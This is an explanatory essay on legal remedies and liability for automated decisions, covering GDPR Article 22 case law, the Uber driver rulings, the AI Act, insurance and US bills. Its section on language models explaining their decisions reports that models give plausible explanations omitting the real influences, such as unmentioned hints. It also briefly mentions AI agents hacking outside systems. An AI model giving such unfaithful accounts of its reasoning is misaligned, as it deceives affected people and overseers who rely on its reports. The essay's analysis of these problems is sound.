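Outside reviewers like Medicare's can help only people who appeal, and few do, partly because many don't know that software was involved or what it got wrong. To get a bad decision corrected, a person needs to be told that a system made or shaped it, with reasons specific enough to show her what to dispute. She also needs a review by someone with the authority and information to change the result, and she needs the company to reverse the decision and repair the resulting harm.

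The baker needs notice, reasons, a reviewer who can change the decision, and a prompt answer when a lender's model misreads her seasonal income. Notice would tell her only that a computer had refused her loan. Reasons might show that her quiet winters had lowered her score, but they would not help if the only employee she could reach could only read that score to her. If a loan officer eventually approved the loan, the baker would already have lost her catering contract while she waited.

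### Article 22 and the credit score

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, addresses all four needs to some extent. Under Article 22, a person has a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on her. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by EU or national law, or made with her explicit consent. Even then, she must be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The company must also tell her that it makes such decisions and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

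Companies could avoid these duties if one calculated a score and another issued the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete the entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

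The judges held that the score was itself a decision under Article 22. They relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not owe the borrower an explanation, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. According to National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*, the judges left it to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contains a valid exception.

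Suppose the baker trades under her own name in Germany, and her bank relies on an agency's score. Since the ruling, she can demand an explanation from the agency and have a person there reconsider the score, though that person can't make the bank lend to her. These rights depend on how heavily the bank relies on the score. If the bank approved 40% of applicants with low scores after looking at their accounts, the agency could argue that the score didn't determine the bank's decisions.

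### What counts as an explanation

OQ's case left open how much a company has to explain. That question arose in the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. Yet the score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good, and its only explanation was that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

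An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling and CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the second court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

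The EU judges did not adopt this list. They held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. A company can't avoid this duty by arguing that its system is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

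An explanation of that kind can be accurate and still unhelpful. Suppose the baker's lender starts every applicant at 720 points, deducts 20 for each month in which her income fell below €2,000 and 2 for every €1,000 she wants to borrow, and refuses anyone below 600. She had four low months and asked for €30,000, so she scored 580. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she had asked for €20,000, or that she would have passed with one fewer low month. Only the second explanation would let her see that the formula treats a normal winter as a sign of trouble, which she could dispute with her annual accounts. The lender should therefore tell her which factors lowered her score the most, not just which change would be easiest for her to make.

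For decades, federal credit rules have required American lenders to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons. Telling her only that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. But these rules do not give her a right to have a person reconsider the application.

The EU judges held that a company cannot decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's rights in each case. This ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A refused borrower may still never see the formula, but the authority or court can now check whether the explanation matches it. The borrower has to complain first, and a complaint can take a long time to resolve. In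 CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract, more than five years passed between CK's first victory and the 2025 ruling.

The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules. If the lender refused to let anyone reconsider the baker's application, she could bring a claim, but she would have to show that a proper review would have got her the loan. If the lender explained its formula honestly and a loan officer reviewed her application and still rejected it, she might have no claim, because a poor prediction from correct data is not necessarily a breach.

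### Drivers removed by software

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have tested these rights more than most people. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three of their cases. In one, Uber had permanently closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Uber's messages to three of them gave no details of the allegations, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

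Uber argued that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and the court had no example of the team speaking to a driver before deciding whether to remove him permanently. By this reasoning, a company that claims to have human reviewers must be able to show what they did. The court also held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

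The Ola drivers wanted to know about the "fraud probability score" and earnings profile that the company kept on them, and how it allocated rides. According to WageIndicator, the court held that the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. The remaining case concerned Uber's ride matching, pricing and ratings.

The drivers still had trouble getting the information they had won. Their union, ADCU, writes in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and roughly how much weight each carried. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. Eurofound reports that the court imposed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. Full compliance would have given the drivers only information,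 because that was all they had asked for in this case. They would have needed further proceedings to recover their accounts or lost earnings.

Regulators have also acted, though slowly. In 2020 a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL. In August 2026 its Dutch counterpart fined Uber about €825 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems had suspended drivers they flagged for fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. The authority also found that Uber's systems had sometimes automatically and permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

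Uber denies ever automating permanent removals and plans to appeal. It says the suspensions were usually brief and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, which can still cost a driver a week's rent. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, and none of the money goes to the drivers. Reuters reports that a Swiss digital rights group is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

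Another group wants the Dutch courts to apply Article 22 to everyday decisions about work. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, it alleges that Uber breaks the article by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human involvement. Uber could reply that losing 80p on one trip is not a significant effect. Whether the effect counts as significant may depend on whether the court considers each trip separately or a year of trips together.

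### What other laws add

Article 22 generally does not apply if a person plays a real part in the decision. Some newer laws cover such decisions too, but differ in what the company must do about a mistake:

| Law | Does it cover a decision that a person makes with a system's help? | What the company must do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually not, unless the person's part is a formality | Let a person reconsider the decision |
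| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for most high-risk uses | Nothing beyond explaining the decision |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Correct it or pay compensation, and prevent a repeat |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, with or without AI | Reverse it |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Yes, if the system was a substantial factor | Correct wrong data and allow an appeal |
| UK rules of 2025 | Not if the person's part is meaningful | Let a person reconsider the decision |

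Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can ask the deployer to explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This would help a job applicant find out whether a recruiter had simply followed the software's ranking. But the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it does not let the applicant demand a review of the decision. Because it covers only high-risk systems, it will also be of little use before the Act's main high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

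The Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps, goes furthest. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A platform must have a human decide whether to suspend or remove a worker, and must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate the worker. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off, which also protects workers who never complained. But the platform conducts the review itself, so a worker who disagrees with the outcome may still have to go to court.

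The Digital Services Act also lets users of online platforms seek an outside review. If a platform removes a post or closes an account, it must give reasons and disclose whether it used automation. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, usually at little or no cost, but the body cannot force the platform to comply. The European Commission has reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. As with Medicare appeals, this figure covers only contested decisions. The Act would help a shop that lost its account on an online marketplace, but probably not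 an Airbnb guest charged for a broken table, because that charge is not a decision about content or an account.

Colorado's act, signed in 2024, takes a broader approach than Article 22. It covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, healthcare and other services. After an unfavourable decision, the deployer would have to tell the person the reasons, how much AI contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if it was technically feasible. But the act protects trade secrets, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so the person could not sue a deployer that ignored them. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, and the AI company xAI then sued in April to block the act.

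The UK has moved the other way with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally allows companies to make fully automated decisions, except with sensitive data such as health records, which remains more tightly restricted. Companies must still tell people about significant decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. A British baker who complains therefore has much the same rights as a German one. The change matters more for people who do not complain, because companies in the EU need a legal justification before they automate the decision at all. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

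### Who has the records?

A deployer can explain a decision only if it has the records, and the developer may hold them instead. The bank in the SCHUFA case could not have explained a score that another company had calculated. The claimants in the Workday lawsuit had similar trouble getting data on applicants. A developer may also have replaced the model by the time somebody complains, in which case nobody can reproduce the decision.

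The AI Act deals with part of this problem. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. But the article specifies in detail what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, so a lender's log could show when the model ran without showing what data it received. The logs may also have been deleted by the time a job applicant learns, a year later, that the same software rejected many other people her age.

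A record that would let an outsider check a decision needs to contain:

- the exact version of the model, with its settings, any written instructions and the threshold in force that day;
- the data as they reached the model, including where each item came from and which items were missing;
- the model's original output, before anyone rounded, summarised or edited it;
- the name or role of any reviewer, what she saw, how long she spent and what she changed;
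- the notice and reasons that the person received, and when;
- any later complaint or correction, and whether the deployer looked for the same fault in other cases.

The entry on missing data would have exposed the fault in the earlier triage example, where the patient's breathing rate arrived after the model had calculated his score. The entry on the reviewer would have helped settle whether Uber's team in Kraków did more than approve the software's findings.

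Storage is rarely a good reason not to keep such records. At 50 kilobytes per decision, a million decisions take up 50 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. The model may be far larger, but the deployer needs only one copy of each version. Privacy is a better objection, because the files describe people's health or finances, and the GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data longer than necessary. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the records under restricted access until the person can no longer bring a claim.

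Deployers can get most of this only if they insist on it when they buy the system. In European injury claims, a court may presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer withholds evidence. People who lose a loan or a job have no equally clear presumption, although the GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they followed its rules.

### When a language model explains its own decision

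A language model can write a clear and polite explanation for any decision in seconds, but the explanation may not describe what produced the decision. If someone asks a model why it rejected an application, it writes text that fits the application, the rejection and the question, rather than looking up a stored record of its calculations. A sensible reason usually fits well even if it played no part in the decision.

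Experiments have shown that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A for new questions where it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for models that write out their reasoning first. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates may now be different.

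The same thing could easily happen in hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate in a list had a small advantage, but an employer is unlikely to tell a rejected applicant that she lost the job because of her place in the list. The employer would probably cite her experience instead, and she might then spend money on a course that would have made no difference.

Some companies may use a language model only to write the refusal letter, after a separate scoring model has made the decision. If the language model receives just the application and the word "refused", any reason it gives will be a guess. It is safer to give it the factors that lowered the score and the number of points each one took off, and have software or an employee check that the letter mentions no other factors.

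An invented reason would not satisfy the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet case, because a company must explain the principles it actually applied. The person who receives the reason can't tell that it is invented, but the deployer can test it by changing the fact it cites and running the case again. Suppose the reason a model gives for rejecting a CV is an eight-month gap in employment. The model rejects the original CV in 97 out of 100 runs, and in 95 out of 100 once the gap is filled. Either the gap hardly mattered or something else was enough to cause the rejection, and in both cases the explanation leaves out what the applicant needs to know.

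Human decision-makers also give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. A model's explanation is easier to check than a person's if the deployer has kept the version of the model that made the decision and the data it received. A reviewer can then rerun the model many times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a loan officer.

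## Would stricter liability or compulsory insurance make decisions safer?

An appeal can correct a wrong decision only after it has harmed somebody. Legislators could try to prevent more wrong decisions by making companies pay a larger share of the resulting losses or insure against them.

### What a precaution is worth

Suppose each decision a company automates has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, for an average loss of $50 per decision. An extra check that halves that chance is worth $25 per decision.

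Judge Learned Hand used this kind of reasoning in a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under his test, a defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Because this check removes only half the risk, it reduces the expected harm by $25, so the company is negligent for skipping it if it costs $10 but not if it costs $30.

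Under strict liability, the company pays for every loss, so it makes the same comparison for its own benefit. If everyone who suffers a loss recovers it in full, both rules produce the same precautions but leave different people with the remaining losses:

| Cost of the check | Rule | Does the company check? | Company's cost per decision | Average loss left with affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
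| $10 | Negligence | Yes | $10 | $25 |
| $10 | Strict liability | Yes | $35 | $0 |
| $30 | Negligence | No | $0 | $50 |
| $30 | Strict liability | No | $50 | $0 |

Strict liability works better than negligence when outsiders can't tell which precautions were available. A developer may know that better training data would halve its model's errors at a cost of $10 per decision. A claimant in negligence has to discover and prove this, whereas a strictly liable developer buys the data anyway because it saves $25 per decision in compensation.

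Htin doubts that courts can currently apply Hand's test to AI, because nobody can say how much effort it would take to verify a model whose reasoning people can't follow. Judges may then infer from the accident itself that somebody was careless. Htin still prefers negligence because strict liability would act as a tax on innovation and could stifle open-source development. Courts could instead treat compliance with a recognised risk-management standard as evidence of reasonable care, and a Texas law already offers developers a defence of this kind. Companies would then know what to do but would have little reason to take a $10 precaution that the standard left out.

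Neither rule works well if few people claim compensation. If only one loss in ten leads to a payout, checking saves the company at most $5 per decision, so the company won't spend $10 on it. Courts could restore the incentive by multiplying damages, as in the earlier example of the insurer that profits from wrongful refusals.

### How liability affects use

Under negligence, a company may also use a system too much. Suppose it earns $20 from each automated decision and spends $10 on the check, and each checked decision still costs the people affected an average of $25. The company keeps $10 per decision, so it automates as many as it can. Under strict liability it would also pay the $25 and lose $15 per decision, so it would automate only decisions worth more than $35 to it.

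Abbott's objection to stricter liability for self-driving cars applies to office decisions too. Suppose a clerk makes the same decisions for $10 each and his mistakes cost people an average of $60 per decision, but the company has to pay for only a third of those losses. The clerk costs the company $30 per decision, while the system, for which it is strictly liable, costs $35. The company therefore keeps the clerk, even though his mistakes do more than twice as much harm as the system's. Legislators could avoid this by making the company strictly liable for the clerk's mistakes as well, but that would be a much bigger change in the law.

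### Companies with too little to lose

A firm with only $10,000 can lose no more than that when its system causes a $50,000 loss, which leaves the affected person $40,000 short. Lawyers and economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Under strict liability, a check that halves the 1-in-1,000 chance of this loss saves the firm only $5 per decision on average, so it skips even a $10 check. Negligence gives it a slightly better incentive, because a firm that checks owes nothing. Checking then saves it $10 per decision on average, so it would break even on a $10 check and skip one that cost $12.

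Compulsory insurance can solve both problems. An insurer that has to pay the full $50,000 needs a premium of at least $50 per decision from a firm that doesn't check and $25 from one that does. The firm therefore spends $10 on checking to save $25 in premiums, and the affected person gets the whole $50,000. Most countries require motor insurance partly because many drivers could not otherwise pay for the injuries they cause.

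But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm checks. If every firm pays the same premium, an insured firm gains nothing from checking, compared with $5 without insurance. The insurer can require the firm to pay the first $10,000 of each loss, but that only brings the gain from checking back to $5.

Small firms may also find insurance too expensive. If an insurer spends $50,000 assessing a model, that adds 5 cents per decision for a firm that makes a million decisions and $25 for a firm that makes 2,000. Supporters of compulsory insurance can reply that a firm that can't afford cover is leaving the risk with its customers. This reply is weaker if the small firm's system is safer than its larger rivals' and the firm can't afford cover only because of the fixed cost of the assessment.

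The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses. It suggests that lighter rules might suit technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars.

### What insurers are doing

Few insurers charge companies according to how safe their AI is. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under "silent" cover, where an ordinary business policy neither includes nor excludes them (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Carrier Management (2026) reports that insurers do not model or price AI risks in commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury, property damage and some harms to reputation. A company that is careful with AI therefore probably pays no less for this cover than a careless one.

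Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, described in National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Form CG 40 47 excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

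By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, though few have yet reached customers' policies. AIG, for example, told a regulator it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that another insurer, WR Berkley, proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. That wording could exclude claims over a lender's scoring model as well as a chatbot.

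Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October 2026 that such exclusions would cause more disputes and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh negotiates for the companies that buy insurance, so it has an interest in broad cover. For now, many AI losses fall under ordinary policies. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) gives the example of a discriminatory hiring tool, which employment practices insurance may cover.

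A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI, often after running simulations to measure how often the system makes mistakes, so the customer gets an outside audit as well as insurance. But the limits are low. Munich Re covers up to $50 million, which the company in the example would use up after about a million unchecked decisions. Some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. The largest developers want billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith of the insurer Testudo said that no one offers that much.

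Insurers are especially worried about many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year from its AI system. If the systems fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is below 1 in 500. If the companies all use one model that fails for all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the single failure could bankrupt the insurer. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million from one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in a widely used model. Some industry officials want the US government to cover the largest losses, which would leave taxpayers with risks that developers profit from.

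Insurance also does little about small, scattered losses. Hardly anyone sues over them, so the insurer has no reason to charge the company more. Nor would insurance help the baker, because liability insurance pays only what the insured company legally owes.

A law that made AI insurance compulsory would also have to specify what the insurance must cover. Otherwise, a company could comply by buying a policy that excludes most of its AI. If no insurer sold the required cover, the law would in effect ban the AI it applied to.

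### Evidence from other industries

Studies of other risks suggest that liability and insurance change behaviour, though not always for the better. In the 1990s Michigan stopped paying to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, so tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that this change reduced leaks by more than 20%.

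Car insurance, by contrast, seems to have made driving more dangerous. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that road deaths rose as more drivers became insured, apparently because insured drivers took less care. Deaths also rose by about 6% where "no-fault" laws reduced drivers' liability for accidents. One likely reason insurance worked differently for fuel tanks is that an insurer can inspect a tank but, in those years, could not watch how a customer drove. An insurer can test an AI model before selling a policy, but the developer may change the model afterwards.

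Liability can also lead people to take precautions that protect only themselves. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty service members could not sue over their treatment. The hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care for these patients, with no measurable harm to their health. This suggests doctors order some care for other patients mainly to avoid lawsuits.

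Human review of AI could become defensive in the same way. If a company can escape liability by having a person approve each decision, it may pay $2 for a signature instead of $10 for a check that works. Strict liability removes this incentive, because the signature doesn't reduce what the company owes. But a reviewer who can be sued personally may still choose whichever answer is easiest to defend.

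Some evidence also supports the fear that liability discourages innovation, but only when liability is high. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs introduced more new products as those costs rose, while those with very high costs introduced fewer.

The evidence about AI developers is much thinner. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) cites a survey in which liability was the main external obstacle for European companies planning to adopt AI, named by 43% of them. The survey recorded what these companies expected before they used AI and didn't measure whether liability made anyone build it more carefully. Individual cases are hard to interpret too. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in each car. By then it had paid a settlement, but it had also lost permission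 to test in Arizona and was under federal investigation, so the settlement may have had little to do with the change.

### The European Union's abandoned directive

The AI Liability Directive would have made negligence easier to prove without introducing strict liability. A court could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presumed carelessness if it refused. A claimant would still have had to show that the system's output caused her loss. But if she proved that the defendant was careless, and the carelessness was reasonably likely to have affected the output, the court would have presumed that it did.

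The proposal covered any loss that national law compensates, including financial loss, so it was broader than the product liability directive. After five years, the Commission would also have considered strict liability and compulsory insurance. Consumer groups and academics strongly supported those measures in the Commission's consultation, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. The baker would have gained little from the proposal, because the lender gave its model correct and relevant data and she would have had trouble proving carelessness.

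The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that the EU should first implement the AI Act fully. She also objected that countries implement directives in different ways (Euronews, 2025). Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would leave companies with 27 national systems (ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). A Liberal member had earlier called the directive unnecessary because she knew of no case that existing law did not cover (Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*).

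The argument resumed in Parliament on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba asked the Commission to bring the directive back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. She also warned that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive but national governments had been reluctant.

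Van Sparrentak's comparison between AI developers and charger manufacturers works best for injuries, but the revised product liability rules already treat the two alike in those cases. The rules leave gaps for financial losses and for harm during testing, before a product reaches the market. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing. Kokalari's answer does not address compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that the Act's fines can punish a company without paying the victim anything.

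### Italy and the United Kingdom

Italy has enacted some of the rules the Commission abandoned. Under Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, anyone who brings a plausible claim over harm from an AI system can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence such as logs and records of human oversight. If the defendant refuses without good reason, the court may treat the claimant's version of the facts as admitted. If the defendant broke a duty under the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. Certification under the Act does not by itself protect the defendant.

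The decree also helps claimants get insurance money. According to Mondaq, a company must tell a prospective claimant within 30 days whether it has liability insurance and with whom. She can then claim directly from the insurer, up to the limit of the policy. This helps if the company is insolvent, provided it had bought insurance.

Italy has also made it a crime to omit required safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or safety. Developers can be convicted for gross negligence, but deployers only if they acted intentionally. Companies face fines of 600 to 1,000 "quotas" (roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million) and can lose licences or public contracts. These penalties give a hospital a strong reason to appoint a reviewer, but less reason to check whether the reviewer catches errors. Both the new crime and the presumption about causation may also have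 little effect at first, because the AI Act's oversight duties do not apply until December 2027.

UK law would change less. The Law Commission proposes treating software and AI as products, which would make their manufacturers strictly liable, but the existing law covers injury and damage to private property, not pure economic loss. The consultation is open until 14 January 2027, and Legal 500 expects a final report late that year. The government would then decide whether to legislate.

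### Bills in the US Congress

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced in the U.S. Senate by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would go further on financial loss than the European measures. It would let people sue a developer for financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury. A claimant could win by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise. The developer would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. In design cases, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, but courts could sometimes infer a defect from the circumstances.

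The baker's loss would therefore count, but her lender might still escape liability. If the lender had bought the model and used it as the developer intended, the court would have to dismiss the lender from the case as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. Yet the lender chooses the threshold and the amount of human review, which can matter as much as the model. The bill deals better with developers that are insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer can be liable in their place, so a bank would have good reason to ask a small developer for proof of insurance.

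Hawley also introduced a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had said it would target reckless design and reckless deployment, which are harder to prove than carelessness. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he argued that agents are products and their makers should answer for them. His fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst mostly stressed the need to keep up with China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

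The RISE Act, which the Republican Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would instead protect a developer from lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor makes an error using its system, provided the developer meets certain conditions. The text on Congress.wiki would override state-law claims except those involving fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. The professional is well placed to notice an unsuitable recommendation, but can do little about a fault in the training data.

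The proposals differ in who pays, for what harm, and what the claimant has to prove:

| Proposal | Who pays | Harm covered | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Whoever was careless | Any harm that national law compensates | Carelessness, and that the output caused the harm; the court could presume the link between them |
| Italy's Decree 160/2026 (in force) | Whoever is liable under existing law, or its insurer | Any harm that existing law compensates | Harm and a breach of duty; the court presumes causation if the duty comes from the AI Act |
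| UK Law Commission proposal | Mainly the manufacturer | Injury and damage to private property | A defect that caused the harm |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, or in some cases the deployer | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect, and causation |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by AI agents | Recklessness, as Hawley described it |

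Federal bills can also reduce protection if they override stricter state laws. The AI LEAD Act would override only state laws that conflict with it and let states provide stronger protection, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*. A discussion draft that the Republican Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 contains similar liability rules and overrides certain state AI laws. Its exceptions may leave many of those laws in place, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on its wording, such a law could remove California's ban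 on the defence that an AI acted autonomously. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends.
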